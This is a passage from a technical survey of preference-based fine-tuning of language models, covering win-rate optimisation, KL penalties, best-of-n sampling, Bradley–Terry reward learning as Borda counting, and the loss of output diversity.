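The opponent and the transform determine which response scores highest. That response gets all the probability if there is no KL penalty, and otherwise the penalty determines how much it gets.

A policy's win rate against a fixed opponent is Σ π(y)W(y), so it is linear in the policy's probabilities. In the three-response example with a uniform opponent, W(B) is 0.033 higher than W(A). Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B therefore adds 0.00033 to the win rate, however much has already moved. The optimal policy always answers B, and would even if B's lead were only 0.0001.

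The win rate of a mixture of responses is a weighted average of their individual win rates, so it can't exceed that of the best single response. It can equal it only if every response in the mixture ties for first place. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for a learned reward. If 51% of annotators prefer the first of two responses and 49% prefer the second, a policy that maximizes reward alone always gives the first.

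The result applies to each prompt separately, so such a model can still give different responses to different prompts. It also assumes a fixed opponent. If the opponent adapts and majority preferences form a cycle, a mixture of responses can be optimal.

### What a weaker penalty buys

The KL penalty isn't linear. Small moves away from π_ref cost very little, but the marginal cost of taking away the last of a response's probability has no upper limit. With π_ref and μ both uniform, the closed form gives these policies for the three-response example:

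| τ | A | B | C | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.280 | 0.513 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.560 | 0.039 | 0.576 | 0.281 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.966 | 0.000 | 0.599 | 0.949 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 1.099 |

At τ = 0.1, the policy gets about three quarters of the possible improvement in win rate over 0.5, mostly because it rarely answers C. Lowering τ to 0.01 adds only 0.023 to the win rate but cuts A's probability from 40% to 3%, although 60% of annotators rank A first. As τ decreases, A's probability rises until the policy's average win rate passes A's win rate of 0.567, then falls.

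*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the closed form that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability. That is correct, but the probability can be tiny. At τ = 0.01, the policy produces C about once in 400 billion responses.

Collapse to one response should be less likely when several responses tie for the top score, because the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as π_ref, however small τ is. Such ties are usual when rewards only mark answers as correct or incorrect, since all correct answers score the same. But a neural network may not be able to represent the optimal policy exactly, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty then favors collapse. Suppose one achievable policy gives varied answers, 98% of them correct, at a divergence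 of 0.5 from the reference, and another always gives the same correct answer, at a divergence of 5. The second policy scores higher when 4.5τ is less than 0.02, which means τ below about 0.0044.

The paper describes this as a qualitative prediction. The prediction fits a pattern that *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports from earlier work in several areas, where trained policies often settle on a few solutions even though others earn equal or nearly equal reward.

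### Fine-tuning on preferred responses

Some methods raise the win rate by a limited amount and need no penalty to hold them back. In the simplest, a developer draws two responses from the starting model, asks an annotator to choose one, and fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen responses. We can work out the win rate that perfect imitation would reach:

1. A response's probability among the chosen ones is proportional to μ(y)W(y), its chance of being drawn times its chance of winning.
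2. The average of W under μ is one half, so the probabilities are exactly 2μ(y)W(y).
3. The new policy's win rate against μ is the average of W over these probabilities, which is twice the average of W² under μ.
4. The average of W² is the variance of W plus ¼, so the win rate is 0.5 + 2 · Var(W).

This is Theorem 5.1 of Zhang and Ranganath. In the three-response example with a uniform opponent, the variance is 0.0141, so the win rate rises to 0.528. The new policy answers A 38% of the time, B 40% and C 22%. Its divergence from the starting model is only 0.030, almost exactly what the KL-penalized optimum would need for the same win rate.

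It also cannot exceed two thirds, however strongly annotators agree. When the winner of two randomly drawn responses faces a third, either one of the three beats both of the others or the three form a cycle. If one beats both of the others, it is equally likely to be any of the three, so the third response wins a third of the time. If they form a cycle, the third response always beats the winner of the first two.

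A stricter filter can raise the win rate further. Let F(y) be the chance that the developer keeps y for training. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate is then 0.5 plus the covariance of F and W, divided by the average of F. If the developer drops every pair that C wins, the win rate in the example rises from 0.528 to 0.584.

Both results depend on people liking some of the starting model's responses more than others. If they like all of them equally, choosing among them doesn't raise the win rate. Selection also helps less once a policy has lost variety. If the starting model were the τ = 0.1 policy from the table, which rarely gives C, one round of fine-tuning on preferred responses would raise the win rate against the starting model from 0.5 to only 0.509.

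Despite the ceiling, fine-tuning on the OpenAssistant dataset reached about the win rate that Zhang and Ranganath's theorem predicted, unlike their reinforcement learning runs described earlier. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF is best in theory, followed by DPO and then fine-tuning, but that the order is reversed for ease of optimization.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the language model's weights, but every answer requires n generations.

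The analysis is simplest when all annotators share one strict ranking of a very large number of responses. W(y) is then the quantile of y under the opponent's distribution μ, so a response that is better than 80% of what the opponent produces has a win rate of 0.8. If the n candidates and the opponent's response all come from the same model, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

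Best-of-n multiplies the original probability of a response at quantile q by n · q^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares this with the highest win rate possible at each level of divergence. The exponential tilt, which is the closed form with W as the reward, achieves that maximum. In this setting it wins 1/(1 − e^(−1/τ)) − τ of its comparisons. The table gives the divergence each method needs to reach the same win rate.

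| n | Win rate | KL of best-of-n | KL of the exponential tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.204 | 1.197 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.833 |

At equal divergence, the tilt's win rate is never more than one percentage point higher than best-of-n's, and the gap is largest at n = 2. Gui and colleagues therefore call best-of-n essentially optimal for the trade-off between win rate and divergence. Best-of-2 also has exactly the maximum win rate that fine-tuning on preferred responses can reach. With one shared ranking, the two methods have the same target, because an annotator choosing between two responses always picks the higher-ranked one.

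Disagreement lowers all of these numbers. In the three-response example, no policy can win more than 60% of comparisons against a uniform opponent. Best-of-2, with candidates ranked by W, wins 55.9% and returns B 56% of the time. Best-of-8 returns B 96% of the time, about as often as the τ = 0.01 policy. So when there are only a few distinct responses, a moderate n can remove as much variety as a very weak penalty. Gui and colleagues' formulas assume many different responses with no dominant one.

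### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Gui and colleagues also train a model to produce best-of-n responses in a single generation. Their method, BoNBoN, combines the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best of n samples with the IPO loss on the best and worst samples. They derive the IPO loss's target from n instead of tuning τ. For n = 8, the target is an average rise of about 18 in the log-ratio between the best and worst samples.

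Neither loss worked well alone. Fine-tuning on the best samples has the right optimum in theory but barely improved on the starting model. As described earlier, training with the IPO loss alone could lower the probabilities of both samples, and the freed probability tended to go to very long responses.

The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8b with dialogue and summarization data. DPO and IPO needed much larger changes in behavior than BoNBoN to reach comparable win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length well, which is a problem for any method that relies on a KL penalty to limit side effects. A single reward model ranked the training samples and judged the final responses, so both used the same ranking, and the experiments can't show how BoNBoN would handle annotators who disagree.

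### When the reward model makes mistakes

These results assume that the system can identify the best candidate. In practice it relies on a learned reward model, and the more candidates it draws, the more likely it is to find one that the model scores too highly.

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are worse than all the others, but the reward model scores them above everything else. The reward model still orders about 98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the candidates include one, which happens 8% of the time with n = 8 and 63% of the time with n = 100. The true win rate against the reference policy peaks at about 82% near n = 10, then falls to 37% at n = 100.

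Earlier work by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal in general, measuring expected reward and assuming that the learned reward was numerically close to the true one. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten changes the measured error but not the response selected. They instead measure how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two typical responses is better, and they evaluate policies by win rate. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if the developer chooses n well.

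A large n still leads to reward hacking in their setting, so they add a regularizer that penalizes candidates the reference policy is unlikely to produce. They prove that the resulting method remains optimal and doesn't get worse as n grows. They also prove that the more complicated correction Huang and colleagues proposed can be arbitrarily worse on win rate. Their analysis still assumes a true reward that ranks the responses, so it covers errors in predicting preferences but not conflicts between people's preferences.

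### Preference collapse and matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a policy that virtually disregards minority preferences. They think a policy should reflect how preferences are divided, so if the reward model implies that 60% of people prefer one response to another, the policy should produce the first 1.5 times as often as the second. This requires π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), whereas RLHF produces π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). The two agree only if τ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

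The reference policy can also cause collapse. With two responses and τ = 1, RLHF multiplies the reference policy's odds by the reward model's odds. If the reference gives a response 10% of the time and 60% of people prefer it, the trained policy gives it 14% of the time. If the reference almost never gives a response, the trained policy will almost never give it either, even if most people prefer it. Strengthening the penalty makes this worse because it keeps the policy closer to the reference, but a weak penalty can eliminate a response that is slightly less popular than the other.

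Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is, so that the optimum is exactly the matching policy. The first version failed badly on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, because almost all strings of words are meaningless and the bonus rewarded the policy for producing them. A revised version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. It reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

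These figures show that the method works as designed, but they are weaker evidence about minority views. The metric compares the probabilities of two specific texts. A text's probability shrinks with every added word, so a long answer can have a far lower probability than a short one even if the model often expresses the same opinion in other words. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a possible reason why the reference policy's odds are so lopsided.

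Matching also lowers the win rate. A policy that gives each of the three responses as often as annotators rank it first would answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. It would win 55.3% of comparisons with a uniform opponent, while a policy that always answers B would win 60%. No choice of τ produces this mix from a uniform reference, because the win-rate objective always makes B more likely than A.

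### How much variety models lose

In practice, models do become less varied after training, but the preference stage isn't always responsible. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints for each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

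| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of two teacher models and lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before it saw any preference data. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and had more variety left for DPO to remove. Neither version trained on the win-rate objective, so the results are only indirect evidence about IPO. They show that low variety at the end of training doesn't prove the preference objective is bad.

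A win rate does not measure how varied a model's responses are, and creative writing shows this most clearly. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the trained models' to about 2.6. Yet a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it did not penalize a model for repeating a good story. The Think version's stories also became more varied in wording as they grew closer in meaning, which hid the repetition.

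Part of the loss comes from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. On that last benchmark, however, the Think version's correct programs were still very similar to each other by a separate measure of code structure.

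*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' responses with that of a target set, and finds that some models' responses are too varied. Supervised fine-tuning could bring models closer to the target whether they start with too much variety or too little.

Training can also break a model in a way that its objective doesn't reward. *ECHO* (2026) traces one such failure to a shift in the model's internal state that is the same for preferred and rejected responses. A loss that depends on the difference between the two barely penalizes this shift, which can grow until one word becomes more likely than the words the model should produce. Across training runs, accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was negatively correlated with an outside judge's scores (ρ = −0.78). Penalizing the shift and excluding it from the ranking loss prevented the collapse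 in runs up to three times the usual length. Most settings used a single random seed.

### When one good answer is enough

Losing variety does little harm for many requests. Someone who asks for a unit conversion or a working function needs one correct answer, and a model that gives the same one every time may just be reliable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) defines success in this way, as returning any one of the acceptable responses to a prompt, of which there can be many. If the reference policy gives an acceptable response with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) · log(1/ε) samples will include one with probability at least 1 − ε. At γ = 0.2, for example, 24 samples are enough for 99% confidence. The system must then identify the acceptable response, which the paper's method does by learning to compare pairs and running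 a tournament among the candidates.

Their framework assumes that a response is either acceptable to everyone or to no one, which fits arithmetic better than a contested moral question. Even when each user is satisfied, repetition can leave people as a group worse off. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 finding by Doshi and Hauser that AI assistance can improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike.

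Some tasks require responses that vary. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites West and Potts' finding that base models do better than their aligned versions at generating random numbers and at games that reward unpredictability. A model that answers "7" whenever someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10 gives an acceptable answer each time, so comparing single answers would not reveal that it never varies.

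People also ask again when they dislike an answer. In the three-response example, a user who prefers A and asks five times has a 92% chance of getting A at least once under the τ = 0.1 policy, but only a 16% chance under the τ = 0.01 policy.

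## Bradley–Terry reward learning as implicit Borda counting

IPO maximizes the win rate by design. Most developers instead fit Bradley–Terry rewards with a logistic loss, either in a separate reward model or implicitly through DPO. Although this loss doesn't explicitly include win rates, under certain conditions the rewards that minimize it rank responses in the same order as W(y). This holds even when no set of rewards can reproduce the annotators' preferences.

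Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that covers any opponent distribution. It assumes that:

- the comparisons are unlimited, so the loss depends on the true preference probabilities;
- each response has its own free score, so changing one reward doesn't change any other;
- both responses in every pair are independent draws from μ;
- some finite set of rewards minimizes the loss.

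Then r(x) > r(y) exactly when W(x) > W(y), for any two responses that μ can produce.

### The proof

The proof sets the slope of the loss to zero.

1. Take two responses, y and z, whose rewards differ by d = r(y) − r(z). Their average logistic loss is −p(y ≻ z) log σ(d) − p(z ≻ y) log σ(−d). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p(y ≻ z), the predicted preference probability minus the true one.
2. Changing r(y) affects every pair that contains y, and z appears in those pairs in proportion to μ(z). The slopes must cancel at the minimum, so Σ μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y ≻ z)] = 0.
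3. Moving the true probabilities to the other side gives W(y) = Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)). Each response's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual win rate.
4. The right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every response, and it always increases with r(y). A response with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa.

No step assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, but Step 1 depends on the logistic loss, because other losses generally have a different slope. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, a 2024 paper, constructs preference tables where a Bradley–Terry ranking puts two competitors in the opposite order from their Borda scores. Minimizing the logistic loss on evenly sampled pairs could not produce that reversal, so the ranking depends on the fitting method. Another method scores each response by how much time a random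 walk spends on it. The walk repeatedly picks another response at random and moves there with the probability that annotators prefer it. In the three-response example, this method gives A and B equal scores.

The sum in step 3 includes y itself, which counts as a tie on both sides. Reward learning therefore follows the version of the Borda score that includes self-comparisons, even if the dataset contains none. The distinction matters for the opponent described earlier, which answers B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, because A leads only if self-comparisons count. The fitted reward for A is 0.09 higher than for B.

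### The fit on the three responses

With a uniform opponent, the fitted rewards are −0.146 for A, 0 for B and −1.173 for C. (Only the differences matter, so B's reward can be set to zero.) They imply these preference probabilities:

| Comparison | True share | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

Every pairwise prediction is off by about 14 percentage points, but the errors cancel when averaged for each response. For example, the model underestimates how often A beats B and overestimates how often A beats C, so A's average win rate is correct. The reward model therefore matches every response's average win rate but predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

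Developers often judge a reward model by how often it picks the winner of a new comparison. On pairs of different responses, these rewards would pick the winner 63% of the time, while rewards that ranked A first, B second and C third would pick it 70% of the time. The logistic loss slightly favors the less accurate ranking because it also penalizes badly calibrated probabilities. Giving A and B the same reward would raise the average loss only from 0.605 to 0.606.

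Real datasets are finite, so sampling noise can also hide the small difference between A and B. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for observed votes: if every pair has the same number of votes, the fitted ranking matches the Borda count. With 100 comparisons per pair in the three-response example, B would rank above A about 80% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 350 comparisons per pair.

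### From tournaments to hidden context

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in step 3 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generated the results. Anderson and colleagues compared Zermelo's method with Borda voting in 2009 and stated the theorem in nearly its current form. Rajkumar and Agarwal explored similar results in 2014 in work on ranking from pairwise data.

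Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the theorem to RLHF and used it to study "hidden context", their term for any information that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes, most obviously, the annotator's identity, but also the date of the comparison, the criterion the annotator applied, and momentary errors of judgment. A reward model without this information has to give each response one score, and the theorem describes how that score combines the conflicting judgments. Their appendix includes a population with the same rankings and shares as the three-response example.

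Some hidden context doesn't change how the fitted rewards rank responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's value, then under a mild condition the fitted rewards still rank responses by their average value. Inattention might add roughly this kind of noise, but a lasting disagreement about values usually doesn't, because it affects some responses much more than others.

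Context is hidden only if the reward model can't infer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues first combined two sets of Anthropic data, one labeled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, but the prompts differed so much that they revealed which criterion applied. To hide it, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data using the other criterion.

Under the theorem, an annotator's influence is proportional to the number of labels they provide, so one who labels ten times as many pairs has ten times the influence. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, calculate how large a group's share of the data must be to guarantee that the learned ranking matches the group's ranking exactly. The threshold ranges from one half to 1 − 1/m for m options, depending on how far apart the group ranks the options that others order differently. In the three-response example,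 the threshold for the largest group is two thirds. That group's share is 60%, which is too small to guarantee that its preference for A over B prevails, and the learned ranking does not preserve that preference.

Lin and Brown also trained reward models on two simulated control tasks where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the other users. In one task, most users wanted a target speed of zero and the rest wanted five. The learned reward was too high for behavior the majority liked.

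### Consequences for RLHF and DPO

RLHF multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/τ), up to normalization. Since r ranks responses in the same order as W, training multiplies B's probability by a larger factor than A's whenever B has the higher win rate. DPO has the same property if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, because its loss is the logistic loss with τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward, and the same proof applies.

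The theorem fixes only the order of these factors, so the final probabilities can be ordered differently. Suppose the reference policy answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, while the comparisons still come from a uniform μ. At τ = 0.44, RLHF produces A 58% of the time, B 41% and C 1%. B's share has grown, but A remains the most common answer.

The gaps between rewards also differ from the gaps between win rates. In the three-response example, they differ almost entirely in scale, because each reward gap is about 4.4 times the corresponding gap in W. With a uniform reference policy, RLHF at τ = 0.44 therefore gives nearly the same policy as IPO at τ = 0.1. The ratio grows as preferences become more lopsided. For two responses sampled equally often, it is about 4 if annotators split 60 to 40 and 9.4 if they split 99 to 1. So RLHF and IPO can have very similar targets on contested prompts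 but very different ones where annotators almost all agree.

A reward model depends on the opponent in the same way as IPO, and its highest-reward response also switches from A to B when C makes up a quarter of the sampled responses. When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, collecting new comparisons from an improved model can therefore change which response has the highest reward, rather than only making the reward estimates more precise.

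### When some pairs are missing

If a dataset doesn't pair responses independently, the slopes still cancel, but each response's predicted and actual wins match only over the opponents it faced. Two responses with different opponents no longer share the function in step 4, so their win totals aren't comparable. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* notes that its proof fails when match-ups are uneven. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* notes that when some pairs are missing, the two rankings can differ even if Bradley–Terry is true. In that case the fitted rewards are the better guide, because raw win totals don't correct for easy opponents.

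With only three responses, the fitted ranking is still a Borda ranking as long as every pair appears, but uneven sampling can give it unintended weights. Some μ would produce the same pair proportions, although it may not match how often each response appears in the data. With four responses, there are six pairs, and there may be no μ that produces their proportions.

Missing pairs can even reverse a preference that everyone shares. Consider this population:

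| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | D | E | G | F |
| 40% | F | D | E | G |
| 10% | D | F | G | E |

Suppose every annotator prefers D to E, but the dataset contains only comparisons of D with F, F with G, and G with E, with unlimited samples of each. D beats F 60% of the time, F and G split evenly, and E beats G 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each response can fit all three results exactly by giving F and G rewards of 0, D a reward of 0.41, and E a reward of 2.20. It then predicts that 86% of annotators prefer E to D, although none do.

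Independent draws from any μ would prevent this, because D does at least as well as E against every opponent. Enough direct comparisons of D and E would also prevent it. If the other three pairs are equally common, D gets the higher reward once these comparisons make up about 7% of the data.

### When responses share parameters

A real reward model computes scores from shared parameters, so raising one response's reward also changes others. Halpern and colleagues point out that this lets the model score responses that no annotator has seen, but it also removes a guarantee. When each response has its own freely adjustable score and draws are independent, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward.

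*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that this property, called unanimity or Pareto optimality, can fail when the fitted reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The result covers a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, and assumes that the data contain every annotator's preference on every pair. The failure is surprising because each annotator's preferences also come from a weighted sum of the same features, so copying any one annotator's weights would satisfy unanimity.

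An example with two features, detail and accuracy, shows how this can happen. For 90% of annotators, a response's value is its accuracy plus its detail, while for the other 10% it is its accuracy minus its detail. The last column gives the rewards that minimize the logistic loss when all six pairs are equally common.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
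| Q | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 1.32 |
| S | 30 | 10 | 2.98 |

Q is as detailed as P and more accurate, so every annotator prefers Q. But the fitted reward is slightly higher for P, because the weight on accuracy is negative (−0.098 per point, compared with +0.132 for detail).

The majority prefers both R and S to P, so each beats P 90% of the time. But S has three times as much detail as R, and a positive weight on detail alone would make the model predict a much larger majority for S. A negative weight on accuracy brings that prediction back down. Only Q and P differ in accuracy alone, and by just one point, so getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss, even though the annotators are unanimous.

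*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), by Hollender and Kraiczy, extends the failure beyond linear rewards to richer classes of reward function, according to Halpern and colleagues. Training the features along with the weights, as developers often do, gives the model more freedom but doesn't make the scores independent. These proofs show that failures exist but don't establish how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference. In Lin and Brown's control tasks, the learned rewards did score safe behavior above unsafe behavior, the one preference all the simulated users shared.

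*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* also notes that no linear reward rule can always reproduce the Borda ranking. In the example above, Borda ranks S above R, R above Q, and Q above P, but the logistic fit doesn't find weights that satisfy all three comparisons. In other cases no such weights exist, so changing the loss wouldn't help.

### When labels record a majority vote

As described earlier, keeping only the majority verdict on each pair moves the win-rate objective toward the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues note that it does the same to Bradley–Terry rewards and describe the practice as common in prominent systems. In the three-response example, all the labels for each pair would then agree, so no finite rewards would minimize the logistic loss, just as DPO has no finite optimum on unanimous labels.

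Siththaranjan and colleagues handle cases like this by adding a penalty on the squared rewards, and they prove that the ranking still follows the scores when all pairs are equally common. A wins the most contests, so it gets the highest reward. (If μ is uneven, the penalty on each response needs the weight μ(y) as well. Otherwise it pulls rarely sampled responses toward zero more strongly and can change the order.)

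When a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects the Condorcet winner, according to a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). This doesn't reliably avoid Borda's disagreement with the majority, because a single label is a poor measure of what the population prefers. If a random annotator labels each of the three pairs once, A and B each have a 36% chance of winning both their comparisons, and C has a 4% chance. The labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. The apparent Condorcet winner is therefore as likely to be B as A.

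Reward models also learn from many prompts at once. If thousands of prompts have responses like A, B and C, and the model treats those prompts alike, the single labels average out to the original 60% and 90%, and the fit returns to the Borda ranking, with B first. So whether the model learns from majority verdicts or averages depends partly on how it generalizes and partly on how many people label each pair.

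### Tests on trained models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial problem where each option is a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, the option's value equals the number itself. From 0.8 upward, its value is twice the number in half of the comparisons and zero in the other half. The average value therefore rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda score rises to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score, including the drop.

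Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the full RLHF pipeline on Gemma 2 2B. The prompt asked for a favorite color, and they generated 2,048 comparisons from the population in their red, green and blue example. They trained one copy of the model as the reward model and used reinforcement learning to train another as the policy. The policy answered red almost every time, as the Borda scores predict, although 60% of the population ranks blue first. When they removed green from the choices, the policy switched to blue. When the population's preferences formed a symmetric cycle, the policy settled on green, although green had no more support than the other colors.

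These tests show that the result holds under approximate training, but both satisfy the theorem's conditions unusually well. The color experiment has one prompt, three very short answers and uniformly sampled pairs. Each pair is compared about 680 times, enough to make sampling error unimportant. A commercial reward model is typically trained on a given pair of long responses at most once. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues more generally for examining such differences before applying voting results to RLHF.

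Some papers state the connection without these limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes widely used Bradley–Terry objectives as implementing "Borda-like aggregation" when annotators differ or context is hidden. It suggests that this could make models sound like a safe average of everyone's views, even without explicit safety training. That is possible, but the color experiment doesn't test it, and a bland response has the highest Borda score only for some populations and opponents.

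A weaker claim holds for real reward models whose final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features. If training reaches a minimum of the loss with respect to those weights, the slope of the loss is zero for each feature's weight, though not necessarily for each response's reward. Every feature then has the same average value among predicted winners as among the actual winners in the training data.

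For example, if one feature marks refusals, the model correctly predicts how often refusals beat other responses across the whole dataset. When pairs are sampled independently, this is the Borda calculation applied to a category. The model can still overrate an unhelpful refusal and underrate a well-judged one, because its prediction is guaranteed to be right only for the category as a whole.

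## Strength of preference and severity of harm

A win adds the same amount to the win rate whether the annotator barely prefers the winner or would suffer serious harm from the loser. For example, H and S might be two responses to a request for health advice, where most people find H a little more convenient but H is dangerous for people with a particular condition. Nine people in ten are better off with H than with S by 0.1 units of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for a person. The tenth is worse off with H by 10 units.

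Suppose that, compared with response S, response H is better by 0.1 units of utility for 90% of people and worse by 10 units for the other 10%. If everyone picks the response that is better for them, H wins 90% of comparisons with S. But replacing S with H changes average utility by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.91. If the comparison distribution μ and the reference policy π_ref are uniform over the two responses, and the regularization strength τ is 0.1, the optimal IPO policy produces H 98% of the time.

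Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup of annotators strongly objects to. This is true only if a strong objection means a low rank. Here H is the Borda winner, and a tenth of the population objects to it very strongly.

### Why transforms and averaging don't help

Choosing a different Ψ can't make S the winner. The difference between the two ΨPO scores is

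g(H) − g(S) = μ(S)[Ψ(0.9) − Ψ(½)] + μ(H)[Ψ(½) − Ψ(0.1)].

Ψ never decreases, so neither bracket can be negative, and H scores at least as high as S against every opponent. A decreasing Ψ would favor S, but it would also favor S in a population where nine people gain 10 units from H and the tenth loses 0.1, because Ψ depends only on the preference probability, which is 0.9 in both populations.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't help either. If 1,000 prompts have responses like H and S, the errors all favor the H-like response, so they add up instead of canceling. A policy that always answers H has a 90% win rate against one that always answers S, but it leaves the population worse off by 0.91 units per prompt.

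Severity can vary between prompts as well as between people. Suppose a new model's answers are better for everyone by 0.1 on nine prompts in ten and worse by 10 on the rest. The new model again wins 90% of comparisons and lowers average utility by 0.91. A policy that could answer each prompt separately would avoid the bad answers, since everyone dislikes them. But a developer choosing between the two models by win rate would pick the worse one. The KL penalty doesn't account for severity either. In the earlier example of a unanimous preference between two responses, IPO at τ = 0.1 still gives the losing response 0.7% of the time, whether that response contains a clumsy sentence or dangerous advice.

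### When win rate agrees with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people. Its percentile for each person is the share of the opponent's responses that the person likes less, counting ties as half. Expected utility averages people's utilities instead, so it reflects how strongly they prefer a response, which the win rate leaves out.

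When the reference policy gives H and S equally often, H is at percentile 0.75 and S at 0.25 for nine people in ten, and the reverse is true for the tenth. Each person therefore contributes a gap of 0.5, whether H and S differ by 0.1 units of utility for that person or by 10.

If everyone's utilities are spread evenly over the same range, percentiles are proportional to utilities, and the Borda score and expected utility agree. If utilities follow a roughly normal distribution, the percentile curve flattens at both ends, so the Borda score gives very good and very bad outcomes less weight than expected utility does.

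The criteria also agree when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's utility. The chance that one response beats another then depends only on the gap between their average utilities, so the response with the higher average does better against every opponent. H and S violate this condition. If we set everyone's utility for S to zero, S has no noise, while H has large, one-sided noise.

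Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with an assistant that helps students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, so the trained assistant mentions the grant less. Low-income students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college.

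The problem isn't simply that majorities sometimes prefer the worse option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking can differ from expected utility even when the majority is right about every pair. The three-response example can show this if we give the groups suitable utilities:

| Share of annotators | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
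| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The majority prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C, which matches the order of the averages. B still has the highest win rate against a uniform opponent.

Expected utility has its own risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Percentiles limit how much any one person can affect the result, which is useful if someone's strong feelings are a poor guide to what is at stake. But in the H and S case, this limit hides real harm to the tenth person.

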